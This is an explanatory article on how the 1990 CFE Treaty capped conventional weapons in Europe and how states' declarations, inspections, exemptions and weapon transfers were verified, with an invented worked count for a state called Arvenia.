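# Verifying limits on conventional arms: ceilings, declarations, inspections and unregistered transfers

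## What did conventional arms treaties limit, and what does it mean to verify them?

Conventional arms control deals with weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, such as tanks, guns and combat aircraft. A treaty that limits these weapons sets a maximum number, called a ceiling. Each state then declares what it has, and the other states check the declaration, partly by sending inspectors.

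The largest agreement of this kind is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty. Its 22 signatories were the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, the opposing alliances of the Cold War. They signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990 after twenty months of negotiation in Vienna. The Pact would have had seven members if East Germany had not merged with West Germany a few weeks earlier.

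### The CFE Treaty in outline

The treaty's area of application was its members' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, including islands as remote as the Azores and Franz Josef Land. It covered more than six million square kilometres. Weapons outside this area, such as Soviet tanks in Siberia or American tanks in Texas, did not count towards the limits.

Inside the area, the treaty capped five categories, together called treaty-limited equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles (chiefly the carriers and fighting vehicles that carry infantry into battle), artillery of 100 millimetres calibre and above, combat aircraft, and attack helicopters. It did not cap warships or troop numbers, though the signatories separately promised not to increase their troops while further talks went on. They could keep building new weapons as long as the total stayed under the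 ceiling.

The treaty's categories follow from its aim. In the preamble, the parties commit themselves to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack" and for large-scale offensive action. An attacker trying to break through a defended line needs armour, firepower and mobility together. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, interpret the treaty's definition of a tank with this in mind. They note that towed guns suit a defender better and might cause less concern.

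They also tabulate what each side declared that it had in the area in November 1990, with the corrections of February 1991. These are the holdings from which the reductions started:

| Category | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Soviet share of the Pact's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle tanks | 24,366 | 31,713 | 20,725 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,228 | 41,832 | 29,890 |
| Artillery | 20,744 | 24,754 | 13,938 |
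| Combat aircraft | 5,708 | 8,368 | 6,611 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,594 | 1,662 | 1,481 |

The NATO column includes the arsenal that united Germany had just inherited from East Germany, so the gap had been wider a year before. Because both alliances had the same ceilings (20,000 tanks each, for example), the Eastern side had to give up about 35,000 items and NATO about 17,000.

The main dates are these:

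- October 1973 to February 1989: earlier talks in Vienna on troop cuts in Central Europe end without a treaty.
- March 1989: the CFE negotiations open.
- 19 November 1990: signature.
- 9 November 1992: entry into force. The Soviet Union has broken up and Czechoslovakia is about to, which brings the number of parties to 30.
- 1995: the reductions are complete, with more than 52,000 items destroyed or converted to civilian use.
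- 2007 to 2023: Russia suspends its participation and finally withdraws, and the NATO members suspend theirs in reply.

Simonet (2025) reports in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* that, after the treaty's first twenty years of operation, more than 72,000 items had been eliminated and more than 5,500 on-site inspections carried out. He had advised the French delegation in Vienna on the treaty.

### Why tanks are hard to count

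The table adds up to about 195,000 machines, and the treaty banned none of them outright. That makes verification harder, because finding one forbidden missile proves that a ban was violated, but finding one more tank doesn't prove that a ceiling was exceeded unless the number of tanks everywhere else is also known.

Units also move tanks to training areas and repair depots, so the number at a base on a given day can differ from the declared one without any cheating. Koulik and Kokoski doubted that even the inspected state could be confident of its own exact figure unless all movement stopped during the count, which the treaty did not require. Aircraft are harder to monitor because a squadron can return within hours to a region it has withdrawn from. Warsaw Pact air forces also painted the same number, in the same colour, on more than one aircraft, so an inspector recording the numbers could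 not tell two aircraft from one seen twice.

Roofs also hid equipment from satellites. The best American and Soviet satellites of the time could identify a single tank in the open, but nobody expected them to track every tank in Europe, and most signatories had no comparable satellites. Jonathan Dean, an arms control specialist quoted by Koulik and Kokoski, expected covered storage to become more of a problem after the cuts. Analysts could estimate a full depot's contents from the size of the building, but that method would fail once many depots stood half empty.

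Weapons also change owners. Within weeks of the signing, NATO defence ministers endorsed a plan to transfer more than 2,700 modern tanks from Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Italy to allies with older tanks, which would scrap those in place of the modern ones. The treaty allowed such transfers, but each one requires matching changes to two states' declarations, and an outsider has to be able to follow both.

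Finally, it is not always obvious which equipment should count. The American M-113 carried infantry, but versions of it also served as command posts, recovery vehicles and ambulances. Police and interior troops also own armoured vehicles, many of which the treaty exempted. Tanks in storage pose a similar problem because they are outside fighting units but can join them quickly. One estimate from the negotiations was that soldiers could get stored tanks ready in three hours, or six if the turrets were 200 kilometres away.

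### The talks that could not agree on a starting figure

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had already spent more than fifteen years trying to negotiate cuts without an agreed count of their forces. The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions began in Vienna in October 1973 and covered East and West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Negotiators measured forces mainly by the number of soldiers. NATO wanted both alliances to reduce their ground troops to about 700,000 each.

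*Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) compares the two sides' counts of Eastern ground forces in the area. In November 1973 the West estimated them at 925,000. The East gave no number until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. The Western estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the East would have had to remove 105,000 soldiers by its own count but more than 260,000 by the Western one, so settling the count would also have settled the size of the cuts.

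According to Brady, Eastern negotiators regarded the dispute as bogus. They held that the two sides were already equal, so each could cut by the same percentage without an agreed count. In 1978 they accepted the common ceiling, on condition that the West accept their data.

Some of the gap may have been innocent, because the West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people who did jobs that normally belong to ground forces. More detailed figures in March 1978 showed that the difference lay mainly in the Soviet and Polish contingents, but it was still about 150,000 when both sides updated their numbers in 1980. The West wanted data division by division. The East replied that the West was using the dispute to find out how Eastern forces were organised. The complaint was plausible, because the details that would settle a dispute over numbers are often the ones a military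 staff most wants to keep from the other side.

The Western figures were also uncertain. The American document collection *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977* contains a memorandum of July 1973 in which Phillip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of the National Security Council staff, warned Henry Kissinger that their data were "turning to jelly". The CIA had just raised its estimate of Soviet ground troops by 70,000, and possibly by 120,000. A revision of that size is close to the gap that the two alliances later argued over for years.

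Besides the disputed data, Brady lists two obstacles to an agreement, the form of the limits after the cuts and the measures for checking them. She also doubts that either side came to Vienna with a strategy for reaching one. The United States wanted an argument against withdrawing its troops from Europe unilaterally, and the Soviet Union agreed to the talks in exchange for a separate conference on European security. Christoph Bluth, who later used newly opened archives, finds that the East sought to preserve its advantages while constraining West German forces. The dispute over numbers was probably as much a symptom of the deadlock as a cause. Still, without an agreed baseline neither side could define compliance, which gave anyone who preferred no treaty a respectable reason to wait.

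Another objection was that the talks focused on manpower when tanks and aircraft did more to upset the balance. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American institute, made this argument in *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* while the talks were still running. The CFE negotiators switched to equipment. A tank at least has a weight and a gun calibre, which two sides can write into a definition and an inspector can measure.

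The new talks also started from better data. NATO published figures for both alliances in November 1988, and the Warsaw Pact followed on 30 January 1989. The two sets differed a good deal, but an American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* placed the Eastern numbers "in the right ballpark". Much of the difference came from counting rules. NATO counted artillery from 100 millimetres upwards, whereas the Pact started at 75 and included mortars from 50. According to Koulik and Kokoski, officials on both sides privately acknowledged during 1989 that the figures did not differ significantly after allowing for such factors. In April 1990, once the negotiators had a common definition of artillery, they exchanged artillery data as a trial, and no one reported a mismatch.

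### What it means to verify

In arms control, verification has three steps. The first is monitoring, the collection of information by satellites, inspectors and other means. The second is analysis, in which specialists combine the information and work out what it shows. Governments then judge whether a state is keeping to the treaty and decide what to do if it is not.

Suppose a satellite photographs 60 tanks at a depot for which the owner has declared 50. Taking the photograph is monitoring. Analysts then have to establish whether all 60 are tanks, and whether ten of them are passing through on their way to repair. Even if the extra ten remain unexplained, the state may be well below its national limit, in which case its declaration is false or outdated but it has not broken the ceiling. Whether to raise the matter, and how forcefully, is a political choice. Lynn Hansen, whom Koulik and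 Kokoski quote, describes this process as analysis of incomplete and often piecemeal data, "sometimes tinged by political considerations".

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true: the 50 tanks exist, are of the stated type, and are where the state says they are. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the declared place and counting. Completeness is much harder to test, because missing tanks may be anywhere, and an empty shed in one town is no evidence about a shed in the next. The Vienna dispute was largely about completeness. The West said that the East had left soldiers out of its count of 805,000, not that it had invented any. The dispute also shows that a declaration can be incomplete without a lie, if the state that wrote it and the state reading it apply different counting rules.

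Koulik and Kokoski distinguish two standards of verification. "Adequate" verification can discover a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to respond. "Effective" verification, as they report the term was used at the time, can detect any violation. It rests on the lawyer's view that even a small violation is a breach and that certain detection deters. The CFE parties settled in practice for the adequate standard because relations had improved, the stricter standard would have cost a great deal, and nobody could keep track of every item. There is also a military argument for the adequate standard. A capable conventional force requires very large numbers of weapons, so a margin of error that would be intolerable for nuclear missiles may be harmless for tanks.

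The parties never agreed on common criteria for "militarily significant", and Koulik and Kokoski concede that the term stays vague without them. They also point out that if inspectors dismiss a few excess tanks as insignificant, the state that owns them may treat the higher number as its new limit. They still preferred that small excesses be discussed quietly, because they thought repeated public accusations over trifles could wreck the treaty. That seems sensible for honest errors, but a state that tests the limit on purpose would also welcome the discretion.

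On the whole they judged the regime adequate for the treaty's original aim of giving warning of a massive attack across central Europe. They wrote in October 1991, before the treaty was in force, so they were forecasting from the text and a few practice inspections. They also had a reservation that still looks right. With the Warsaw Pact gone, its former members had begun to worry about one another and about Moscow, and a build-up too small to matter between two alliances could threaten a single country or a group within it. The inspection system was not designed to detect build-ups that small. One per cent of the Soviet Union's declared tanks in the area came to 207, more than the 205 that Norway, which shares a border with Russia, had declared in all.

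## How were the ceilings written so that weapons could be counted?

The CFE negotiators defined what counted as a tank and set several limits that applied to the same tank at once. Equal totals for the two alliances alone would not have protected a country like Norway, because one side could have stayed within its total and still massed its tanks on a single border.

### Limits on groups, states and regions

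The broadest limit applied to each alliance's members as a group. Article IV of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) allowed each group at most 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in the area of application. The limits took effect 40 months after the treaty entered into force and were meant to end the East's numerical advantage. No more than 18,000 of the armoured combat vehicles could be of the more heavily armed types, so a group with the full 30,000 would have at least 12,000 plain troop carriers.

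Each state also had its own ceiling. The members of a group divided the group's total among themselves, and each notified the other parties of its maximum. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), the package with which President George Bush asked the Senate to approve the treaty, explains why. The negotiators first intended to make the combined total of 40,000 tanks legally binding. One extra tank anywhere could then have put all 22 states in breach, so they moved the figure to the preamble, where it is only an aim.

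A country could change its national maximum with 90 days' notice. If the maximums in its group already added up to the group's limit, it could raise its own only if another member lowered its maximum first or at the same time. A member that simply owned fewer tanks than its maximum did not create room for an ally.

The treaty set a separate limit on bridge-laying vehicles, which help an attacker cross streams and gullies. Each group could have 740 in active units, but the treaty did not divide this total into national shares. The State Department conceded in its legal analysis, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, that this left no formal way to hold an individual state responsible for an excess.

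A further rule capped any single state at about a third of the two groups' combined limit for tanks (13,300), armoured combat vehicles (20,000) and artillery pieces (13,700), and at about 38 per cent for aircraft (5,150) and helicopters (1,500). In practice this affected only the Soviet Union. It had declared 20,725 tanks in November 1990, so the rule alone required it to remove at least 7,425. Its 1,481 attack helicopters were already just under the cap.

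To address the concentration of weapons, the negotiators drew four areas, each inside the next, and set the regional limits below for each group. "Active" tanks are those outside the special storage sites described later.

| Area | NATO territory | Eastern territory | Tanks allowed to each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | Germany, Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 active |
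| Centre plus next ring | adds Britain, France, Denmark, Italy | adds the Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev military districts | 10,300 active |
| These plus outer ring | adds Spain, Portugal | adds the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 15,300, of which 11,800 active |
| Whole area of application | adds Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey | adds Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet border districts | 20,000, of which 16,500 active |

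These limits overlap, so the figures can't be added together. An active tank in Munich counts against all four limits, while one in Madrid counts against only the last two. A group can therefore move tanks outwards from the centre fairly freely, but can move them inwards only up to the smaller limits of the inner zones. The Soviet Union, which was withdrawing from Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, insisted on a clause confirming that it could station the returning equipment in the next zone out, up to that zone's limit. Aircraft and helicopters had no regional limits because they are so mobile.

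The last row adds the flank zone, where each group could have 4,700 tanks in active units, the difference between the limits for the whole area (16,500) and the three inner areas (11,800). The State Department explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* that, without a flank limit, a group could in theory have moved its whole arsenal to the flanks. Each group could temporarily send another 459 tanks there, with no more than 153 going to any one state, but the text set no time limit on "temporary". Russia later disputed the flank limits.

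Regional limits also complicate verification, because a state can exceed them by moving a tank it legally holds across a district boundary. Under a single ceiling, it would have to acquire another tank to exceed its limit.

### The fence

The distinction between active and stored tanks had two purposes. The United States wanted to keep large stocks of equipment in Germany for troops who would fly in during a crisis, and NATO wanted fewer weapons in units that could attack without warning.

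The treaty defined storage sites but not active units, and it counted everything outside a storage site as active, including tanks in ordinary depots. A storage site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could not contain a firing range or training area, and only guards, operating staff and maintenance crews could be stationed inside.

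A state had to give 42 days' notice before taking tanks out of storage, stating the dates, destination and purpose, and had to return them within 42 days unless they were being rebuilt. Each group of states could have at most 550 tanks out at a time under this procedure. For repairs, a state could take out up to ten tanks per site, or a tenth of the site's stock if that was less, without notice.

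The fence was probably more useful for detecting the removal of weapons than for delaying it, because a state could put a storage site next to an active unit. But if a column of tanks left through one of three known gates without notice, that alone would be a breach, and it could be proved without counting the rest of the country's tanks.

### What made a tank a tank

The definition describes a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured vehicle with heavy firepower, mobility and protection that is not designed mainly to carry troops. The vehicle must also run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through 360 degrees. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour, so the figure does not depend on how the tank is loaded when someone weighs it. The negotiators added a last clause to cover future wheeled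 vehicles that meet the other criteria, because Italy was developing one, the Centauro.

A designer could avoid a ceiling by building a weapon just below the measurements that define it. The treaty has two safeguards against this. First, a vehicle of at least 6 tonnes with a 75-millimetre gun that does not qualify as a tank is a "heavy armament combat vehicle", which counts as an armoured combat vehicle. Second, according to the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the general description takes precedence over the measurements. If a state built a tank with a smaller but more capable gun, the Joint Consultative Group could rewrite the criteria to include it. The group decides by consensus, however, so the state that built the tank could block the change.

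The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists existing equipment by name, so the definition is not left to interpretation. The tanks it names range from the American M-1 to the Soviet T-34, a Second World War design, and each counts as one tank whatever its age. Every version of a named type also counts. The entry "M-60" covers the M-60A1 and the M-60A3, so a state cannot take a tank off the list by giving it a new suffix.

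On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, the states exchanged photographs that linked the names to actual machines. The photographs showed each type from the side, the front and above, and were annotated with data such as calibre and weight. The protocol prescribes black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres, with the vehicle filling at least 80 per cent of the height or width. A measuring rod with alternating black and white half-metre sections must appear beside the vehicle so that an inspector can judge scale.

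This worked less well where the same machine could have different equipment. The Soviet Mi-8, for example, is listed both as an attack helicopter and as a support helicopter, a category with no ceiling. An Mi-8 that can fire guided weapons counts as an attack helicopter, and the owner declares which kind each one is.

### The MT-LB and its double

The treaty called the command-post or radio version of a troop carrier a "look-alike" if it resembled the carrier from outside, had no gun of 20 millimetres or more, and had been built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count towards the ceiling, but states had to report them, with a photograph of the inside. Only versions named on a list qualified, so an unlisted command version counted as a carrier even if it had no room for infantry.

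The Soviet MT-LB, a lightly armoured tracked vehicle, was hard to fit into this arrangement. East European armies carried infantry in it, and so did Soviet units in the far north, where it handles snow and ice well. Elsewhere the Soviet army mostly used it to tow anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit. Soviet negotiators wanted it excluded. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, which carries the State Department's account, NATO accepted a Soviet compromise under which an MT-LB altered for towing would count as a look-alike and any other as a troop carrier.

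For this modest alteration, a workshop removed the squad's seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the wall and floor at six or more points. The work did not have to take place at a site open to inspectors.

The Soviet Union then reported that it had 10,200 MT-LBs and that only 1,300 of them were unaltered at signature. The other 8,900 were left out of the count and the calculation of what it had to destroy. They were equivalent to almost 30 per cent of the 29,890 armoured combat vehicles it declared.

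Most MT-LBs really did tow guns, so not all 8,900 should be treated as evasion. The State Department thought the alteration removed troop-carrying capacity as effectively as those on many NATO look-alikes. But the alteration is hard to check because the two versions look the same from above. On the ground, the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* let an inspector have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, though the owner may cover sensitive equipment. Whether a vehicle counts therefore depends on changes to seats and welds that a workshop could presumably reverse.

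### Seven exemptions

Every item in the five categories counted if it was in the area, whichever organisation held it, unless one of seven exemptions applied. The Soviet Union soon claimed that this rule did not cover equipment in its naval infantry and some other forces. The right-hand column of the table is an assessment of how a state might abuse each exemption, not a record of what any state did.

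| Exempt items | Conditions | What the exemption could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In manufacture, including factory tests | No fixed number | Finished tanks that the army has left at the factory |
| Used only for research and development | No fixed number | Combat-ready tanks at a proving ground |
| In historical collections | No fixed number | Old tanks in running order |
| Decommissioned and awaiting disposal | At most eight notified sites; 250 items or 1 per cent of holdings, whichever is greater | A reserve that the owner does not intend to scrap |
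| Awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it | At undeclared sites, or at no more than ten declared ones | Tanks without a real buyer |
| Held by internal security forces | Armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters only | A second army with light armour |
| In transit between two places outside the area | Seven days in total | Reinforcements that stop on the way |

Three of the seven exemptions, those for manufacture, research and historical collections, have no numerical limit. The main safeguard for these is a phrase at the head of the list, which requires each exemption to be consistent with the state's "normal practices". According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American analysis, a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research in the years before 1990 could not suddenly exempt 500 for that purpose. However, a state had to explain itself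 to the Joint Consultative Group only if it had reported an unusually high number in more than two successive annual exchanges and someone asked. The test also depends on knowing what was normal before the states began to exchange data, which the other states presumably had to learn from their own intelligence.

Decommissioning let a state at its ceiling take old tanks out of service, bring in new ones, and scrap the old ones afterwards, without leaving its units short in between. A cap on decommissioned equipment was meant to stop the state from keeping the old tanks as a hidden stock. For most states the cap was 250 items, of which no more than 200 could be ground equipment. The Soviet Union's cap was one per cent of the 72,645 items it declared in November 1990, or about 726. Inspectors could visit the decommissioning sites, and the state could not refuse them.

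The export exemption looks weaker because an owner could keep equipment for sale at a place it had never declared, where inspectors had the least right to go.

The exemption for internal security forces, such as the Soviet KGB and interior ministry troops, did not cover tanks, artillery or specialised attack helicopters. It covered up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles per state, and any above that number counted towards the ceilings. The treaty set no such limit on the exemption for armoured personnel carriers.

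### Getting down to the ceiling

Each state's "reduction liability" was the number of items it had to destroy or otherwise eliminate. The minimum in each category was:

liability = the larger of (holdings at signature, holdings at entry into force) − notified maximum

The formula used the larger figure, so a state could not shorten its list by moving tanks out of Europe after signing. The formula did not count tanks that had left before signature.

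Each state had to meet at least 25 per cent of its reduction liability within 16 months of entry into force, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of it within 40. No ceiling applied until then, so a state could remain above its maximum as long as it reported its holdings and kept to the schedule. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, required lower totals at fixed points along the way. The CFE arrangement suited equipment that is hard to count, because for three years the other states mainly had to confirm that a known number of tanks had been destroyed. They could watch this at the declared reduction sites, with no quota on visits, and the host state could not refuse them.

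A tank counted as destroyed once its owner had followed one of four procedures, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* sets out:

- Cutting: workers take off the turret, sever the gun barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech, cut two sections out of the ring in the hull where the turret sits, and cut away the parts of the hull that hold the final drives.
- Explosives: charges in the gun, hull and turret go off simultaneously, splitting the barrel and cracking the hull.
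- Crushing: the gun is cut as above, and the hull and turret each lose at least 20 per cent of their width.
- Smashing: a heavy ball breaks the gun mounting, visibly deforms the breech and cracks or bends the barrel.

The general standard behind these details was that the owner must not be able to restore the item for military use. States could salvage parts, such as aircraft wings, that were not listed for destruction.

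Each item had to arrive at the site as a single assembled piece. Otherwise a state could have destroyed a turret from one wreck and a hull from another in front of inspectors and kept a working tank. Items were eligible only if they came from the area of application and the state had declared them at signature.

States could convert a limited number of tanks to civilian vehicles, put them on static display or use them as targets instead of scrapping them. They could also disarm some combat-capable training aircraft and remove the guided weapons from multi-purpose helicopters, which then no longer counted toward the ceilings.

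### A worked count

Take an invented state, Arvenia, with a maximum of 850 tanks. It declares 1,050 at signature and exports 50 before the treaty enters into force. Its liability is still 1,050 − 850 = 200. It has to eliminate 50 tanks by month 16, 120 by month 28 and 200 by month 40. Some years later, after it has brought new tanks into service, the vehicles on its territory that someone might call tanks are these:

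| Vehicles | Number | Treatment | Counted as tanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In army brigades | 640 | Counted, active | 640 |
| In a fenced, designated storage site | 120 | Counted, stored | 120 |
| In an ordinary depot | 40 | Counted, active | 40 |
| With the marines | 30 | Counted, active | 30 |
| With interior ministry troops | 10 | Counted, active | 10 |
| Light tanks of 14 tonnes with a 76-millimetre gun | 20 | Counted as armoured combat vehicles | 0 |
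| On the production line | 25 | Exempt | 0 |
| At a proving ground, for research only | 12 | Exempt | 0 |
| In a museum | 8 | Exempt | 0 |
| Decommissioned, at two notified sites | 60 | Exempt | 0 |
| Awaiting export | 45 | Exempt | 0 |
| On a train between two places outside the area, day three | 10 | Exempt | 0 |
| Total | 1,020 | | 840 |

Arvenia has 840 tanks that count toward its maximum, which is ten fewer than it is allowed. Of these, 720 are active and also count toward its group's limits on active units. A satellite that photographed everything in the open might show 1,000 full-weight tanks, and whether Arvenia is in compliance depends on the status of the other 160.

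If the train is still there on the eighth day, its ten tanks count and Arvenia is exactly at its limit of 850. If the foreign buyer also cancels, the 45 tanks awaiting export count too, and the total rises to 895, which is 45 over the limit. An inspector would see no change, because none of those 45 tanks has moved. Arvenia could correct the excess by taking 45 of its oldest tanks out of service and sending them to its decommissioning sites, where the cap of 200 leaves room for another 140.

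## What did states have to declare, and what did the declarations leave out?

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, the 22 governments gave one another lists of their forces in the area of application. The Soviet Union named its regiments, gave their locations and stated how many tanks each had, although the East had refused to supply figures for each division in the troop talks of the 1970s.

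The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* specified what the lists had to contain. Koulik and Kokoski report that the United States wrote most of it and that the other states agreed to it in the last few days before the signing. The haste may explain some early errors. Germany and several other European countries soon corrected what an American official called "gross mistakes" in their data. The protocol allowed 90 days for corrections, and the corrected figures counted as if the states had supplied them at signature.

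Outside estimates were an uncertain check on the declarations. The American declaration implied that the United States had kept more than 6,800 tanks in Europe before it sent some to the Persian Gulf, about 1,000 more than expected. American intelligence at first had higher figures for Soviet forces than Moscow declared, but later lowered them, which closed much of the gap. Article XIII of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* provides that receiving a declaration does not mean accepting it.

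### What an entry contained

For each brigade or regiment, a state gave the unit's name, its place in the chain of command, its peacetime location with coordinates, and the number of each type of equipment it held. An invented entry might list the 14th Tank Regiment, part of the 3rd Tank Division, at a named barracks, with 94 T-72 tanks, 40 BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and 18 self-propelled howitzers. The lists also included support helicopters and look-alikes, so if a state converted ten troop carriers into look-alikes, they stayed on the list in a different column.

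A false total is harder to sustain when a state has to declare its weapons unit by unit. Suppose a state wants to hide 300 of its 3,000 tanks. If it only has to publish a total, it can declare 2,700, and an inspector can't check that number at any one site. If it has to list tanks by unit, it must subtract the 300 from particular units. It can take a few off the figure for each of many regiments, but then an inspector who visits any of them may count more tanks than the state declared. Or it can leave out three whole regiments, but then their division looks too small on paper.

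Soviet combat units had standard tables of equipment, so an analyst could compare a declared regiment with the standard and ask about any difference. Jonathan Dean, quoted by Koulik and Kokoski, thought that NATO needed the unit figures less to calculate the cuts than to give inspectors a baseline, fixed in advance, for checking the same unit afterwards.

Armed forces had good reason to dislike declaring each unit's location and equipment, a combination that Koulik and Kokoski note is sometimes called "battle intelligence". NATO had wanted data down to the battalion, while the Warsaw Pact insisted on stopping at the regiment, its basic level of administration. The final text requires data down to the brigade or regiment, plus any battalion that is independent or stationed separately.

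States declared less detail about equipment outside the regular forces. A state gave the location of tanks held by its interior troops, but only a total for each administrative region for their armoured personnel carriers, so the declaration did not show inspectors where the carriers were kept. For equipment used in research, it gave one total per category. It had to identify a site with weapons awaiting export only if the site normally held more than 15 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and guns combined, more than five combat aircraft, or more than ten attack helicopters. The protocol has no entry for weapons still in manufacture or in historical collections.

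Even the full entries gave quantities by type without serial numbers, so an analyst could see that a regiment had 94 tanks in two successive years but not whether they were the same 94.

### Objects of verification

The declarations also listed what other states could inspect. Most of these "objects of verification" were brigades, regiments, air wings or independent battalions that held equipment subject to the limits. Storage sites, repair units, training schools and airfields also qualified if they held such equipment permanently or routinely. Sites where states destroyed their surplus equipment qualified too. Units outside the regular armed forces did not, even if they had armoured vehicles.

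A declared site is a piece of ground with one or more objects on it. The American air base at Bitburg in Germany had one object, a fighter wing, while Warner Barracks in Bamberg had three.

The number of objects mattered because it determined how many inspections a state had to accept. NATO had expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600, but the first Soviet list had 895, which Moscow later revised to 910. Soviet officials said that they had merged some understrength units and reduced the number of vehicles at some training areas to below the threshold for declaring them. They also gave figures for three other changes:

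- Negotiators from both sides had agreed not to count 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe, because all their limited equipment had already left.
- Withdrawals from Eastern Europe had removed another 80 sites.
- The Soviet army had apparently taken all limited equipment out of its chemical, communications and control units, which eliminated 360 objects.

If those figures are right, they account for 560 of the roughly 700 missing objects. None of this was necessarily improper, but it meant that a state could reduce the number of foreign visits by reorganising, without giving up any tanks. A distance rule made merging even easier by letting a state treat battalions as part of one object if they were within 15 kilometres of each other or of their headquarters. The declared holdings work out at about 80 limited items for each Soviet object and about 46 for each of NATO's 1,899 objects.

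### Keeping the lists up to date

States had to repeat the exchange 30 days after the treaty entered into force, at the end of the reduction period, and on 15 December each year. In December, each state declared the holdings it would have on 1 January, 17 days later.

Between these exchanges, a state had to announce a permanent change in the structure of its forces at least 42 days ahead. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more from the last annual figure, the state had five days to report the new number. A regiment with 100 tanks could therefore lose nine without the state having to report it until December, and ten such regiments could lose 90. As worded, the 10 per cent rule covers combat and support units but apparently not independent storage depots, which the protocol lists in a separate paragraph.

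A state that transferred weapons to an organisation outside its armed forces, such as the interior ministry, had to give notice no later than the day the transfer took effect. States also had to list, for three years after withdrawal, former declared sites that no longer held any equipment but that their armed forces still used. Other states could then watch those sites by satellite in case equipment returned.

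### The stock-flow balance

Anyone who receives such lists year after year can check one against the next. For tanks, the sum is the one that a warehouse uses for its goods:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction − losses

If a state starts the year with 500 tanks, builds 40, exports 10 and scraps 30, it should end with 500. If it declares 470, 30 tanks are unaccounted for. To run this check properly, an outsider needs all of these quantities, preferably from different sources. CFE parties sent their figures to all the other parties, but those figures did not correspond to the quantities needed for the check.

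| Term | What a party reported | What the report did not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | Holdings on 1 January, by type, unit and site | Serial numbers |
| Production | New weapons once they entered service, in an annual total that also included imports | Factory output |
| Imports | Part of the same total | The supplier |
| Exports | Weapons leaving service, in an annual total of all removals; separately, the number awaiting export | The buyer |
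| Destruction | Reductions under the treaty, with their own notices; later, decommissioned weapons as part of the removals | How the owner finally disposed of a decommissioned weapon |
| Losses | No line of their own in the annual exchange | The number and the cause |
| Closing stock | The next year's opening stock | Serial numbers |

A tank built for a foreign customer might never enter service. It would then appear in the exchange only if it was awaiting export when the state drew up its figures.

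States also had to report weapons that crossed the boundary of the treaty's area of application. Each December, a state reported how many of its armed forces' weapons limited by the treaty had entered the area during the past 12 months, and whether they had come as an organised unit. It also reported how many had left and remained outside, giving their last reported location in the area but not their new one. States did not report weapons that left and returned within seven days, an exception meant for training and similar activities.

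Other states could use these totals to check whether a government's figures were consistent, but the check would not reveal an undeclared delivery of tanks if the government also left those tanks out of its declared holdings.

Parties did not have to give separate notice when one handed tanks to another. If both countries lay inside the area, the rules on entry and exit did not apply, because the tanks never left it. The giver included them in its annual total of removals for that type, the receiver included them in its total of additions, and neither had to name the other. An unexplained rise in one country and a fall in another might suggest a transfer, but new production in the first and scrapping in the second could cause the same changes.

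The negotiators wrote two-sided rules for some changes but not for ordinary transfers. When a state temporarily sent extra tanks to an ally on the flanks, both the sender and the host had to notify everyone. During the reduction years, a state could lower the number of weapons it had to destroy only if another member of its group notified a matching increase in its own holdings or in the number it had to destroy. The negotiators may have left out ordinary transfers because they were thinking of the balance between two alliances, which does not change when one ally gives tanks to another.

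A later revision, the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), would have required each party to account for every treaty-limited weapon in the area and to transfer such weapons there only to other parties. It would also have let any state raise the matter if a government lost control of such weapons. The agreement never entered into force.

### What the negotiators left out

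Monitoring could have supplied the missing information. Permanent observers at the gates of tank factories would have counted production, and checkpoints at the edge of the treaty area would have recorded arrivals and departures. Resident observers and ground sensors would have monitored bases between inspections, and a tag on every weapon would have made up for the missing serial numbers. Koulik and Kokoski report that members of both alliances proposed such measures, including production monitoring, permanent posts and advanced tags, but the treaty contains none of them.

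Unlike the other measures, tags turn a ceiling into a ban on untagged weapons, so a single untagged tank proves a violation. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, was developing a tag made of clear acrylic containing reflective mineral particles. The particles settle in a random pattern, which an inspector can record and compare at the next visit. Another design combined a bar code with a plastic cast of a small patch of the weapon's surface, which has a unique roughness visible under an electron microscope.

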